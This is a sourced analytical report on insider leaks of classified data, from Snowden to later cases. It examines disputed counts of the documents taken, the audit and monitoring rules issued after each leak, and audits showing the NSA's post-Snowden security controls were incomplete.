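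The House committee's footnotes repeatedly cite an NSA paper called "Recollection Summary Paper", which is probably a trace of this work. Marcy Wheeler, a journalist who writes about national security, called this source "odd and unreliable" in emptywheel's *Working Thread*. The title more likely refers to collecting the files again than to someone's memories. In Manning's case, an examiner did something similar when he re-ran her download commands for the Guantánamo files. This method can show what a download would have returned on a given day, but not which of the files the person then moved to a disc or memory stick.

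### Touched, copied and disclosed

Reports of how many documents Snowden took range from tens of thousands to 1.8 million. Much of the confusion comes from treating three quantities as one. A document is "touched" if Snowden's account or software opened it, "copied" if he took it out of the building, and "disclosed" if he gave it to someone else. The NSA could count only the touched documents with any confidence.

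In May 2014, shortly after he retired, Alexander admitted to an Australian newspaper, "I don't think anybody really knows what he actually took with him" (quoted in The Intercept, 2014). He said the agency could accurately count only "what he touched, what he may have downloaded". He had earlier estimated how many documents Snowden had shared with reporters, according to iTnews' *Snowden leaked 200,000 NSA documents*.

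| Date | Who gave the figure | Number of documents | What it described | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Alexander | 50,000 to 200,000 | Shared with reporters | iTnews |
| October 2013 | Current and former officials | Tens of thousands | Downloaded | Dawn |
| December 2013 | Ledgett, who did not dispute others' estimate | More than 1.7 million | Taken | Threatpost |
| February 2014 | Intelligence officials | About 1.7 million | Accessed | TIME |
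| May 2014 | Alexander | More than a million | Touched, perhaps downloaded | The Intercept |
| June 2014 | A senior intelligence official | About 1.5 million, down from 1.77 million | Probably downloaded, whereabouts unknown | Lawrence Journal-World |
| September 2016 | The House committee | About 1.5 million | Removed | House Intelligence Committee |

The figure of about 1.7 million appears in December 2013 as the number of documents Snowden took, and two months later as the number he accessed. Michael Flynn, then director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, explained how documents accessed could come to be counted as documents taken. The Century Foundation quoted him as saying "We assume that he took" every document he could reach.

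The House committee used stronger language than its evidence supported. In its summary, it states as fact that Snowden removed more than 1.5 million documents, but in the body of the report it refers at one point to "nearly 1.5 million documents" that the intelligence agencies *assess* he removed. The committee was therefore repeating an official judgement, not a count made as the files were removed.

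According to a footnote, the 1.5 million documents came from NSANet and JWICS and did not include 374,000 blank documents that Snowden had downloaded from an Army messaging system. If they had been included, about one file in five would have been blank, as emptywheel pointed out. The blank files support the committee's view that Snowden copied in bulk without looking at each item, since nobody would have picked them out by hand. They may also help to explain why the estimate fell from 1.77 million, although subtracting 374,000 from that figure leaves about 1.4 million, not 1.5 million.

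To assess the damage, the intelligence agencies sorted the documents into three tiers. The first contained documents that the media had published in whole or in part. The second contained unpublished documents that, judging by the forensic evidence, Snowden would have collected along with the published ones. For example, if a newspaper printed one set of slides from a folder that his software had copied in full, the unpublished files in that folder would belong in the second tier.

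The definition of the third tier is blacked out in the committee's report, but Ignatius had described it in his column as documents that officials assumed Snowden had taken, though they didn't know where the documents were. An official told Ignatius that there were about 300 documents in the first tier, 200,000 in the second and 1.5 million in the third. This doesn't quite match the committee's account, in which 1.5 million is the total Snowden removed.

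According to the House Intelligence Committee, news organisations had published or mentioned less than 0.1 per cent of the 1.5 million documents by August 2016, or fewer than 1,500. The evidence that Snowden had taken documents was strongest for this small group. For most of the 1.5 million, the claim rested on inference.

### The cost of not knowing

The Pentagon dealt with the uncertainty by assuming the worst. It reviewed all 1.5 million documents "out of an abundance of caution", the House Intelligence Committee wrote, to find the greatest damage the leak could have done. Officials at first considered the possibility that Snowden had compromised the communications networks the military uses to command its forces. By June 2014 they thought that fear might have been too extreme, according to the Lawrence Journal-World.

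According to report highlights published by the House Intelligence Committee, the review had identified 13 high-risk issues by June 2016, eight of them related to military capabilities. The committee said that American troops would be at greater risk in a future conflict if Russia or China had the information. This conditional wording suggests that little was known about where the documents had gone.

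Techdirt's *Pentagon Report That Supposedly Shows How Much Harm Snowden Caused* objected that the Pentagon had assumed Snowden took everything he touched and gave all of it to reporters, and that politicians were treating this assumption as a finding. This is a fair criticism of how politicians used the review, but it is less persuasive as a criticism of the review itself. If a military planner does not know whether an opponent has seen a plan, it can be sensible to act as though the opponent has.

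A complete log would have reduced this work but not eliminated it. With a reliable list of the files Snowden had copied to removable media, the Pentagon could have ignored those he had only opened. It still would not have known who had seen the copied files, because network logs cannot record who reads a file after it leaves the network.

The intelligence agencies chose to review much less. They concentrated on the first tier and were still reviewing it in May 2016. They had not assessed the damage from the other two tiers, which worried the House committee. Wheeler, writing in emptywheel, more hopefully thought the agencies might trust the security of the unpublished documents or have some way of knowing that no more copies were in circulation. That is possible, but they might also have decided that reviewing more than a million files would cost too much.

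The uncertainty extended to the NSA's equipment. CBS News reported that the agency had replaced every computer in its Hawaii offices, and most of the cables, in case someone had planted something that could "go off later". A CBS reporter put the cost at about $26 million. The House Intelligence Committee estimated that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars to limit the damage from the whole leak and would eventually spend billions.

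### The dispute over the House report

The committee published a short summary of its findings in September 2016, three months before the full report. A campaign for a presidential pardon for Snowden was growing, and Oliver Stone's sympathetic film about him was just reaching cinemas (Common Dreams, 2016). Barton Gellman, one of the four journalists who had received documents from Snowden, called the summary "aggressively dishonest" in an article for The Century Foundation, a think tank.

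Gellman mainly attacked the committee's claim that Snowden was a habitual liar. The summary stated, for instance, that Snowden never obtained the equivalent of a high-school degree. Gellman had seen a state test report showing that Snowden scored 3,550 in May 2004, when the pass mark was 2,250, and received his diploma in June. The summary also stated that Snowden left Army training because of shin splints, not the broken legs he claimed. Gellman had seen Army papers with a diagnosis of stress fractures in both shins.

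The full report partly answers both points. In one footnote, the committee acknowledges that an associate of Snowden claimed to have seen records of the diploma, but adds that Snowden wrote in 2006 that he had no degree "of ANY type". In another, it accepts that untreated shin splints can develop into stress fractures, but says it found no evidence of a training accident. Gellman still had the better evidence, because he had looked at the records, while the committee relied on an NSA security official for the Army discharge.

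These mistakes are a reason to be cautious about the committee's portrait of Snowden. They cast less doubt on its description of the copying, most of which came from the NSA's technical papers. Gellman did not address that description in detail because he wrote before the full report came out.

He did challenge the number of documents, and that criticism is strong. He wrote that senior intelligence officers had repeatedly admitted they could only guess at it, and he quoted Flynn and Alexander as evidence. Ben Wizner, Snowden's lawyer, called the figure of 1.5 million "nonsensical" in The Intercept (2016). Glenn Greenwald, another of the journalists who received the documents, had earlier called the figure of 1.7 million a "pure fabrication" in The Intercept. "Fabrication" goes too far, because Alexander had said in the same interview that the agency could accurately count more than a million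 documents that Snowden had touched, though it was a mistake to describe those documents as stolen.

### Snowden's own account

Snowden agrees that he touched far more files than he took. In a 2014 *WIRED* interview, quoted in Techdirt's *Snowden Says He Purposely Left Clues For NSA* (2014), he said he had deliberately left traces so that investigators could tell the files he had copied from those he had only opened. He hoped the traces would show the NSA that he was a whistleblower and not a spy, and give it time to change code words and revise its plans before the stories appeared. He believed the agency had missed the traces and reported the total number of files he had touched. "I didn’t figure they would be completely incapable," he said, as quoted in Truthdig's *Surveillance, Spying Practices Have Brought U.S. to ‘Brink of the Abyss’*.

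According to emptywheel, Snowden has also said that he made the July 2012 downloads while moving files from Maryland to Hawaii as part of his job. A log could confirm a large transfer on 12 July, but it could not show whether he already planned to leak the files. The committee may therefore have dated the start of the downloads correctly but been wrong that he intended to leak the files at that point.

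In his memoir, *Permanent Record* (2019), Snowden writes that he built a system called Heartbeat, which automatically gathered documents from across the intelligence agencies' networks so that colleagues could read them in one place. He says nearly all the documents he later gave to journalists came through it. At one point, an administrator elsewhere noticed that a machine in Hawaii was copying every record in his database, and he blocked it. He restored its access after Snowden showed him how Heartbeat worked. If this account is accurate, a colleague noticed the copying but let it continue because the system had an official purpose.

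The public evidence can't show whether the traces Snowden described to *WIRED* existed. He has an interest in making the number of stolen documents look small, just as officials had an interest in making it look large. His account is also hard to reconcile with his use of a workstation that the NSA's auditing did not fully cover, although he may have wanted to avoid notice while copying and still have his actions understood afterwards. Even if investigators had found the traces, they could not safely have relied on them, because a suspect who leaves a trail on purpose can also choose what to leave out.

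## Which controls were ordered after each leak, and were they carried out?

President Obama's order to protect classified networks from insiders was nine months old when Snowden began his mass downloads in July 2012. The order made the NSA's director and the Secretary of Defense jointly responsible for technical safeguards across the government. Detailed rules on what computers should record came later, between November 2012 and February 2014. The NSA also began 40 projects of its own after Snowden's leak in June 2013, and three years later the Pentagon's inspector general checked its progress on seven of them.

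### Discs and smart cards

In August 2010, just after WikiLeaks published the Afghan reports, the Secretary of Defense commissioned two studies of how the military handled classified information. They found that units abroad relied too heavily on removable media and that the department had only a limited ability to detect unusual behaviour on its classified networks. Teresa Takai, the Pentagon's chief information officer, and Thomas Ferguson, a senior intelligence official, described what the department did next in their *Joint Statement for the Record* (2011), written for a Senate hearing on 10 March.

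The quickest remedy was to stop computers from writing to discs. The department did this on most SIPRNet machines with the Host Based Security System (HBSS), a security program that runs on each computer and reports to a central office. Where HBSS wasn't fully installed, technicians removed the disc-writing software, took out the drives or changed the machine's settings. By March 2011 about 12 per cent of SIPRNet machines could still write to removable media. HBSS reported every write on those machines as it happened, as well as attempts to write without permission. This supplied information missing from the server logs in Manning's case, none of which could show when a file was copied to a disc.

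The exempt 12 per cent probably still amounted to tens of thousands of machines, since SIPRNet had between 400,000 and 500,000 military users. Takai told the senators that most of these machines were in "deployed areas of operation", where Manning had also worked (hearing record, Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks*, 2012). Units there had to pass data to allies and to weapons systems on other networks, so the department let them keep writing discs and relied on other restrictions, such as kiosks that required two people.

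The department also planned to give all its SIPRNet users a smart card containing a digital credential, so that server logs could record the cardholder and not just the machine. Many SIPRNet sites were protected by passwords, but others had little or no access control, and administering thousands of passwords took a lot of work. The department aimed to issue 500,000 cards by the end of 2012 and to make every SIPRNet web server require one by mid-2013. The login that CIDNE's developers had added by June 2013 may have been part of this plan.

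The cards could in principle also restrict what each person saw, according to their role. Takai and Ferguson acknowledged that this would do little in a case like Manning's. They wrote that it might keep a financial analyst away from intelligence reports, but a general intelligence analyst would still need "access to enormous amounts of data".

For alerts, the department was counting on the Audit Extraction Module, a program the NSA had developed. It would use records that computers already kept to report selected questionable events to network administrators. A trial was due that summer. Commercial monitoring tools could do much more, but they were expensive even on small, uniform networks, and the department expected trouble installing them widely.

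### Why had nobody done this earlier?

At the hearing, Senator Susan Collins pointed out that Congress had already passed a law requiring military and intelligence agencies to install audit capabilities on classified systems. She and Senator Joseph Lieberman had written it in 2007. She said her credit card company could spot an odd purchase almost at once, yet the military had missed more than 250,000 downloads in under two months.

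Ferguson answered that the department had started installing HBSS in 2008. By the time of Manning's leak it was on about 40 per cent of systems in the continental United States, but units in Iraq and Afghanistan did not have it. He gave three reasons for this gap. Those units' networks were "cobbled together" from different systems, so each one would have needed separate work, commanders wanted to move information quickly, and the department had worried mostly about outside intruders. "We took a risk," he said. He added that people had also failed to follow existing security rules.

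His answer is plausible and unusually candid for an official at such a hearing. But it means that three years after Congress required better auditing, the department had not provided this protection in the war zones, where users had the most freedom to copy files.

The State Department took the simpler step of removing its cable database from SIPRNet. This had a limited effect on sharing because the department sent most cables through other channels, including JWICS, and kept those open. Patrick Kennedy, the department's under secretary for management, told the senators that it had posted about 250,000 cables to the database and sent 2.4 million through other channels over the same period. The department was also monitoring its own classified network with an automated tool that looked for anomalies, which a team of analysts then investigated.

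The Federation of American Scientists (2012) quoted written answers that officials sent the senators after the hearing. Ferguson and Takai wrote that merely knowing about the monitoring "creates deterrence of willful mischief", but the quoted answer offered no evidence for this. Corin Stone, of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), wrote that the FBI and CIA had "robust" programmes that could track what users opened and, to varying degrees, flag excessive downloads. Stone placed the NSA among several agencies whose capabilities were still "maturing", and said others lagged behind.

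### Four sets of rules

Between October 2011 and February 2014 the government issued four main documents on monitoring insiders. President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 on 7 October 2011. The National Insider Threat Policy and its Minimum Standards followed on 21 November 2012. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for classified and military computers, issued an instruction on audit logs (CNSSI 1015) in September 2013 and a directive on insiders (CNSSD 504) on 4 February 2014.

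| Document | What agencies must record | How they tie it to a person | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13587 | No particular events | No particular method | Agencies assess their own programmes and report every year; outside officials can also assess them |
| Minimum Standards | User activity on all classified networks | Insider-threat staff receive usernames and aliases along with the audit data | Insider-threat staff, at no fixed interval |
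| CNSSI 1015 | Log-ins, file access and deletion, writing to external media, printing, use of administrator rights, access to the logs themselves | Each event must be attributable to a user | Staff who collect, correlate and analyse the logs |
| CNSSD 504 | Keystrokes, the content of emails and chats, screen images, the movement of files | The data must be attributable to a specific user | Analysts, using a system that can identify unusual behaviour |

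*Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011) mostly assigned responsibilities. Every agency that operated or used a classified network had to appoint a senior official, set up a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance every year. The order covered contractors as well as employees. It also created a task force, led by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it a year to write binding minimum standards. All of this was "subject to the availability of appropriations", so an agency without the money could do less.

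The task force missed its deadline by about six weeks. By the time the standards came out, Snowden had been downloading for four months. Agencies then had 180 days to establish their programmes. If that period began on the date of the memorandum, it ended on 20 May 2013, almost exactly when Snowden flew to Hong Kong.

The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) reproduces the standards. Agencies must be able to monitor user activity "on all classified networks", either themselves or through an agreement with whoever runs the network. All employees with clearances must sign a form accepting that the agency may monitor them and use the results against them, and a banner on each network must repeat the warning. Employees receive training within 30 days of starting work, and once a year after that, in how to recognise and report a possible insider.

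The standards also require agencies to give the insider-threat team access to audit data, print logs, reports of unauthorised removable media, door records, disciplinary files, travel records and financial disclosures. This addresses a weakness in both earlier cases, where the records were split between offices. A large download may look like normal work until somebody notices that the same person was recently reprimanded or keeps entering the wrong building at night.

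The standards are much vaguer about review. Agencies must be able to "gather, integrate, review, assess, and respond to" the information, and must resolve each matter in a "timely" way. But the standards don't specify how often anyone should look at the logs, which events should raise an alert or how quickly a reviewer must respond. The task force wanted to leave room for agencies of very different sizes. As a result, two agencies could both meet the standard even if one checked alerts within minutes and the other took weeks.

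### Beyond the audit log

CNSSI 1015 listed the events to be logged, which the earlier documents had not done. The list, reproduced in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), includes exports of information, after-hours use of administrator rights and attempts to switch off logging. An agency could therefore no longer satisfy the rules with a log like CIDNE's, which recorded who wrote reports but not who read them.

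CNSSD 504 went further and required user activity monitoring. According to the National Insider Threat Task Force's summary, *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* (2017), the directive defines this as the ability to watch and record what a particular person does, at any time and on any device they use to access government information. An agency must be able to do at least five things: record keystrokes, capture the full content of applications such as email and chat, take screenshots, track a document even after somebody renames or moves it ("file shadowing"), and attribute all of this to a specific user.

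The 2024 guide lists the same first four items, but its fifth is the ability to set alerts based on what a user does. The two lists probably differ less than they seem, because the 2017 summary includes a separate instruction for agencies to feed the data into a system that can identify unusual behaviour. Still, an agency that followed only one of the lists might concentrate on attribution and neglect alerts, or the reverse.

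The guide also says that good audit logs do not amount to user activity monitoring, though it notes that people commonly think they do. Suppose an analyst opens a report, copies three paragraphs into a chat window and sends them to a friend. An audit log might show that she opened the report and used the chat program, while user activity monitoring would show the three paragraphs. This greatly helps investigators, but it also means that the agency holds a record of nearly everything its staff type, so the standards require it to limit who can see the results.

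The task force says agencies need analysts as well as monitoring software, because analysts choose what should trigger an alert, read the results and put them in context. Some agencies can watch a user's screen almost live, and the more advanced ones use statistics to find and drop triggers that don't work well.

The guide also describes a more basic problem, that agencies misunderstand who is responsible for monitoring which network. When an agency uses a classified network that another agency runs, the two need a written agreement on who monitors it and who receives the results. A third agency may provide only the cables and connections and be unable to see what users do, but the guide warns that people often wrongly assume it is doing the monitoring.

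In the same month as CNSSD 504, the White House issued a memorandum on reducing the risk of "high-impact" leaks. It ordered corrective measures for classified networks, including steps to reduce the particular risks that privileged users pose, according to ODNI's *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019). By then, the NSA had been working on that problem for eight months.

### How the NSA's new controls work

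The NSA started its "Secure the Net" campaign in June 2013, while journalists were publishing the first stories from Snowden's documents. The campaign grew to 40 initiatives to tighten controls on computer systems and data and to increase oversight of staff. Five of the controls are worth explaining in detail because AI companies could use versions of all of them. Censors blacked out many of the NSA's exact procedures, so the examples here show how such controls generally work.

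**Two-person access to machine rooms** means that no administrator is alone with a server, where they may be able to do things that network controls would prevent or record. If a disk fails, for example, two people on the approved list identify themselves at the door, and the second stays while the first replaces the disk. An entry log names both of them. The server sits in a locked rack, so the pair can reach only the machine they came to repair. The lock matters because the second person may be inattentive, or may not know enough to recognise that a colleague has opened the wrong machine.

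**Two-person transfer to removable media.** Suppose an analyst needs to send a map to an allied unit on another network. Her computer can't write to a disc, so she asks a data transfer agent, who is authorised to move data this way. The agent checks the file's contents and destination. A second authorised person must then take part before the machine will write the disc, and the system records the transfer. The analyst therefore needs two other people to cooperate, or one if she is a transfer agent herself.

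**Two-stage authentication.** This control involves only one person, despite the similar name. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), the main public source on how the campaign went, defines it in its glossary as requiring administrators to use at least two separate sources of authentication. These might be a password and a physical token, so somebody who learns a colleague's password still can't log in as that colleague without the token. The control also makes the log more trustworthy, since the name in an entry is more likely to be that of the person at the keyboard, but it doesn't restrain an administrator who logs in as himself.

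Privileged users may be able to read other people's files, change permissions or alter log settings, so an agency has to trust or watch each of them. It can reduce their number by removing everyone's extra rights and making each person apply again with a reason. People who changed jobs years ago, or who received the rights for a single project, should then lose them.

The NSA also sorted its privileged users into tiers, so that people received only the rights their tasks required. Tier 3 seems to have been the most powerful. According to the House Intelligence Committee, Congress directed the NSA to apply a two-person rule to its Tier 3 administrators but only to some Tier 2 administrators.

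**Fewer data transfer agents.** Disabling the disc drives on most computers achieves little if a large share of the staff have permission to use the remaining ones. Some of the NSA's data transfer agents had the job of moving data for others, and the rest were privileged users who needed removable media for their technical work.

### What the auditors found

The NSA's director wanted all 40 initiatives finished by June 2015. That month the agency told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34. The House Intelligence Committee wrote that many, including some fairly simple ones, were still unfinished in July 2014, and that four remained open in August 2016.

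Congress asked the Pentagon's inspector general for an independent check. The auditors worked from January to July 2016 and focused on seven initiatives about privileged access because they considered these riskier. They read policies and logs, interviewed staff and tried to open server racks themselves. They issued a classified report that August, and the public version has many passages and nearly all the numbers blacked out.

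| Initiative | When the NSA reported it complete | Auditors' verdict in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Design a new model for system administration | December 2014 | Effective |
| Count the system administrators | August 2013 | Effective |
| Two-person access to machine rooms | Still under way | Partly carried out |
| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Still under way | Partly carried out |
| Cut the number of privileged users | July 2013 | Not effective |
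| Cut the number of data transfer agents | March 2014 | Not effective |
| Use technology to oversee privileged users | Date not public | Not effective |

The two initiatives that passed were a design and a count. The NSA needed both, and during the count it removed privileges from people who didn't need them. But neither initiative directly stops an administrator from copying files or alerts anyone to the copying. The controls that could do either were all incomplete or ineffective three years after the leak.

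The auditors visited the NSA's headquarters, its Texas centre, its data centre in Utah and a laboratory at North Carolina State University where the NSA is a tenant. They found that staff followed a consistent process for deciding who could enter the machine rooms, but that every site except the headquarters had unlocked server racks and other exposed equipment inside. The NSA also lacked guidance on key management, which here probably means the keys to the racks.

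The NSA had introduced two-stage authentication for some but not all of its highest-risk administrators. Officials told the auditors they had followed no formal process for deciding which Tier 2 administrators to include first, which makes it hard to know whether those left out posed the least risk.

The NSA's attempt to cut the number of privileged users went wrong at the start because the agency did not know how many it had. In June 2013 it gave ODNI a figure from a spreadsheet kept by hand. When the auditors asked for the spreadsheet, officials said they no longer had it. Between July and September 2013, the agency removed privileged access from a group of users and made them apply by email to get it back. The deputy chief information officer said the agency had chosen the group arbitrarily. The remaining privileged users did not have to apply.

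This exercise gave the NSA its first reliable baseline, but the agency reported that baseline as a reduction by comparing it with the earlier figure it couldn't support. The number of privileged users then rose steadily until at least May 2016, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General.

The NSA had also kept its list of data transfer agents by hand, and the file became corrupted in the months before the leak. Officials estimated how many agents there had been but admitted that they could not substantiate the estimate. In January 2014 they made all agents reapply, a more thorough approach than they had taken with privileged users. By March they had received fewer applications than the estimated number of agents, so they declared the initiative complete. The number of approved agents grew over the next 12 months.

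An increase after a fresh start can be reasonable. Some people probably lost access they needed and took a while to ask for it back. The deputy chief information officer also told the auditors that the agency had designed the exercise only to identify and vet agents, never to reduce their number. A longer list of vetted agents may well be safer than a shorter list that nobody can find. But the initiative's stated purpose was to reduce the number of agents, and the NSA had reported doing so.

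The auditors concluded that the NSA had not fully carried out the seventh initiative, which was to introduce technology to oversee what privileged users did. Most of their explanation is redacted. Of the seven initiatives, this one is the most closely related to audit trails and could most directly have produced an alert about an administrator in Snowden's position.

The auditors did not choose sites or interviewees at random, so their findings can't be used to estimate how many racks were unlocked across the NSA. They did not visit Hawaii, where Snowden had worked. They also did not examine two-person transfer to removable media, which the House Intelligence Committee had named as one of the Secure the Net initiatives that would have stopped him, so the audit doesn't show whether the NSA carried out what may have been its most important new control. Since the auditors picked the initiatives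 they thought riskiest, the NSA may have done better on the other 33.

However, the audit casts doubt on the NSA's own count of 34 completed initiatives. The agency had reported the cuts in privileged users and transfer agents as complete, but neither had achieved its aim. The count is therefore better read as the number of initiatives on which the NSA had taken some action.

### The NSA's reply

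The auditors blamed the poor results on the lack of an overall strategy. The NSA had chosen its actions in working groups and informal discussions that nobody wrote up, and it had not decided in advance how to tell when an initiative was finished. Officials sometimes wrote the internal report on an initiative after declaring it complete. The agency did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016. Its deputy chief information officer told the auditors that it had been "more concerned with taking an action than assessing specific risks".

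The NSA asked the inspector general to reword that sentence. Gregory Smithberger, the agency's chief information officer, preferred to say that the NSA had taken "tactical" steps with a "sense of urgency", because it needed to limit the danger quickly after the leak. He wrote that finishing everything by June 2015 had not been feasible. He also objected to any suggestion that the NSA could have eliminated insider risk. He said there were "no silver bullets" but that several layers of defence had significantly reduced the risk, and he called the agency's quick progress "a good news story".

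The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General agreed that the NSA had been working in a fluid situation, that it had reduced some of the insider risk, and that nobody could eliminate that risk. But it left the sentence unchanged because it thought the NSA should still have written a plan.

Urgency was a good reason for the NSA to remove people's access in July 2013 without a careful study, since it did not know whether someone else was copying files. But it is a much weaker reason for having no way to measure progress in 2016. Acting quickly also didn't require the NSA to report the initiatives as complete.

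Smithberger agreed with all the recommendations, but the auditors found several of his answers incomplete. His plan for two-stage authentication left out some system and network administrators, and his plan for monitoring did not cover everyone with privileged access. The auditors asked him to reconsider by 27 September 2016. Congress also told the NSA to produce a plan for finishing its security improvements by the end of 2018, including on systems outside its own buildings.

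Some of the same problems remained two years later. In July 2018 the NSA's inspector general published an unclassified version of its regular report to Congress for the first time. The inspector general reported that the agency had not properly implemented two-person access for data centres and equipment rooms, that many system security plans were inaccurate or incomplete, and that staff were not properly scanning removable media for viruses. Two-person access had been among the agency's first responses to Snowden's leak five years earlier.

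### The rest of the government

Other agencies were slow too. Congress had set a deadline of 1 October 2014 for the main intelligence agencies, the FBI and the Department of Energy to apply the Minimum Standards fully on their most sensitive networks, according to the House Intelligence Committee. In August 2016 the CIA's inspector general found that the agency had not introduced multi-factor authentication, such as a physical token, for ordinary or privileged users of its main systems. The Pentagon had planned to give every SIPRNet user a smart card by the end of 2012.

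The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined six parts of the Defense Department in 2015. All six had begun building programmes based on the Minimum Standards, but only three had established a baseline of normal activity. The other three therefore had no sound basis for alerts about unusual patterns of activity.

Private contractors had longer to comply, although Snowden worked for contractors the whole time he was copying files. Companies with classified programmes had until 30 November 2016 to set up insider-threat programmes, according to FCW's *The proper perspectives on defending against insider threats* (2017). They had to monitor their classified networks but not their unclassified ones. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees contractors' security, has since been working on a way to rate how mature these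 programmes are. DCSA's *Insider Threat* lists user activity monitoring as one of five areas the rating would cover.

Around 2018, the National Insider Threat Task Force published a framework for agencies that wanted to go beyond the Minimum Standards. In its FAQ, the task force addressed why it was doing this when "many" agencies had still not fully met those standards. Monitoring seems to have been one of the harder requirements. In a table of the standards, ODNI (2021) listed monitoring "at least one classified network" beside monitoring all of them, probably as interim and final stages. If so, an agency could reach the interim stage without monitoring users on its other classified networks.

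The Pentagon ordered another round of changes after Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, leaked classified documents in 2023. The following year, the National Insider Threat Task Force wrote that it had assessed more than 97 departments and agencies and that the government had made "considerable progress". It also called getting every agency to meet the minimum standards "just the first step", which suggests that some agencies still did not meet them almost 12 years after they were issued.

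## What happened in later leaks, when monitoring was in place?

From late 2012, government standards required agencies to monitor what users did on every classified network, but insiders continued to take documents. Seven cases between 2016 and early 2026 give some idea of how much the monitoring helped, although it differed from case to case. For example, Reality Winner's agency kept good print records, while Joshua Schulte worked on a CIA network with no user activity monitoring.

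In every case, the facts that matter are what the computers logged, what made someone look, how long the copying had already lasted, how much the person took, and whether they knew of the monitoring. All seven should at least have had formal notice of it, because the 2012 standards required everyone with a clearance to sign a form accepting monitoring. It is harder to establish what they expected the monitoring to catch, though some left clues.

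### Two bulk thefts

The FBI arrested Harold Martin in August 2016, the same month the Pentagon's inspector general reported that several of the NSA's new controls weren't working. Martin had worked at the NSA and other agencies for a series of contractors, the last of which was Booz Allen Hamilton, which had also employed Snowden. According to the indictment, he took classified material home for about 20 years, continuing into 2016. Agents seized about 50 terabytes of data and thousands of printed pages, though prosecutors never said publicly how much of the data was classified.

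Investigators apparently found Martin with outside help. That summer a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. Politico reported in 2019 that an account linked to Martin had sent odd Twitter messages to researchers at Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, shortly before the tools began to appear, and that the company told the NSA. Prosecutors never charged him with passing anything to anyone. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to keeping national defence information, and a judge sentenced him to nine years. The public case rested on what agents found at his home, and nothing in it suggests that an alert had raised suspicion about him.

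Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence. On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced a large collection of the centre's tools and documents, which it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), a partly censored internal inquiry, called this the "largest data loss in CIA history". The task force concluded that an employee had stolen the data in spring 2016 and that the agency had learned of the theft only from WikiLeaks's announcement about a year later.

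The centre worked on a separate development network called DevLAN, which had neither user activity monitoring nor a robust audit log. Users shared administrator passwords, which would have made attribution difficult even with a good log. The CIA had no effective controls on removable media there, and users could access old data indefinitely. Schulte's lawyers later used these weaknesses in his defence, arguing that hundreds of employees or contractors might have had access to the same information, according to ITPro's *CIA Vault 7 leak blamed on "woefully lax" attitude to cyber security*.

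The CIA task force wrote that DevLAN nevertheless complied with all of the agency's own requirements. Yet Congress's deadline for applying the national standards on the most sensitive networks had passed about 18 months before the theft. The task force said the CIA had been an early leader in securing its main computer system but had let individual units run their own "mission systems" and largely police themselves. Reviews of privileged users also concentrated on administrators of the main system. An agency could therefore make real progress on monitoring and still leave some of its most damaging secrets on an unmonitored network.

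The missing logs also made it almost impossible to tell how much was stolen. The task force estimated that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It had to reason partly from what WikiLeaks published. For example, it judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder of finished tools, because that folder was better protected, its several terabytes were harder to export, and WikiLeaks was publishing less useful versions of the same tools.

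Prosecutors later matched the published material to a backup from early March 2016 and presented evidence that Schulte had opened that backup on 20 April. A CIDNE engineer had used a similar method to date the copying of the war reports, and both methods depended on data that nobody had kept as a security log. Prosecutors also said that Schulte had deleted logs to hide what he did. One jury could not agree on the main charges in 2020, but another convicted him in 2022. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years, a term that also covered possession of child sexual abuse images.

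The task force believed that monitoring and better auditing "could have deterred, detected, and possibly prevented the theft". The detection claim is the easiest to accept, because a rule can flag a large copy from a backup. The deterrence claim is a guess about a man who, according to prosecutors, knew about the existing logs and tried to remove them.

### Print records

On 9 May 2017, Reality Winner, a linguist working for a contractor at an NSA site in Georgia, printed one report about Russian attempts to hack American election officials. She mailed it to The Intercept, and a reporter there showed a copy to the government to check that it was genuine.

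The FBI's affidavit describes how investigators traced the copy to Winner. Creases in the pages suggested that somebody had printed the report and carried it out by hand. The agency's records showed that six people had printed it. Investigators checked their desk computers and found that only Winner had exchanged emails with The Intercept. Her emails were about a podcast, not the report, but they gave the agents a lead. She admitted the leak when they questioned her at home on 3 June, two days before the story appeared. In 2018 a judge sentenced her to five years and three months.

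The logs were very effective for tracing this leak to a person, whereas most of the systems Manning used had identified at most a machine. But for three weeks Winner's printout looked no different from the other five, and nobody had a reason to read the list until the reporter enquired.

On 17 October 2024, Asif Rahman, a CIA employee since 2016, printed two Top Secret documents about Israel's plans to attack Iran, photographed them and sent them to people who were not authorized to see them. By the next day they were on several social media platforms with their classification markings intact, according to the Justice Department. The documents were less than a day old when he took them, according to The Dissenter's *CIA Analyst's Plea Deal Adds Further Intrigue To Espionage Act Prosecution*, so probably few people had opened them.

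The FBI arrested him in Cambodia on 12 November, 26 days after he printed the documents. *Man Charged in Leak of Classified Documents About Israeli Military Plans*, a press report reposted by the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center (MCAC), gives the place of arrest but not how agents found him. Harici's *Former CIA analyst sentenced to three years for leaking Israel’s military plans* adds that investigators traced the download of the two documents to his station at the US embassy in Phnom Penh. Harici is a Turkish news site reporting second-hand, so this detail needs some caution, but it fits the short time between the leak and the arrest.

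Cyprus Mail (2025) reported that he had already printed five other documents, marked Secret and Top Secret, in spring 2024 and carried them home. If those printouts raised an alert, it didn't stop him from printing more in October. Printing classified reports is normal for a CIA analyst.

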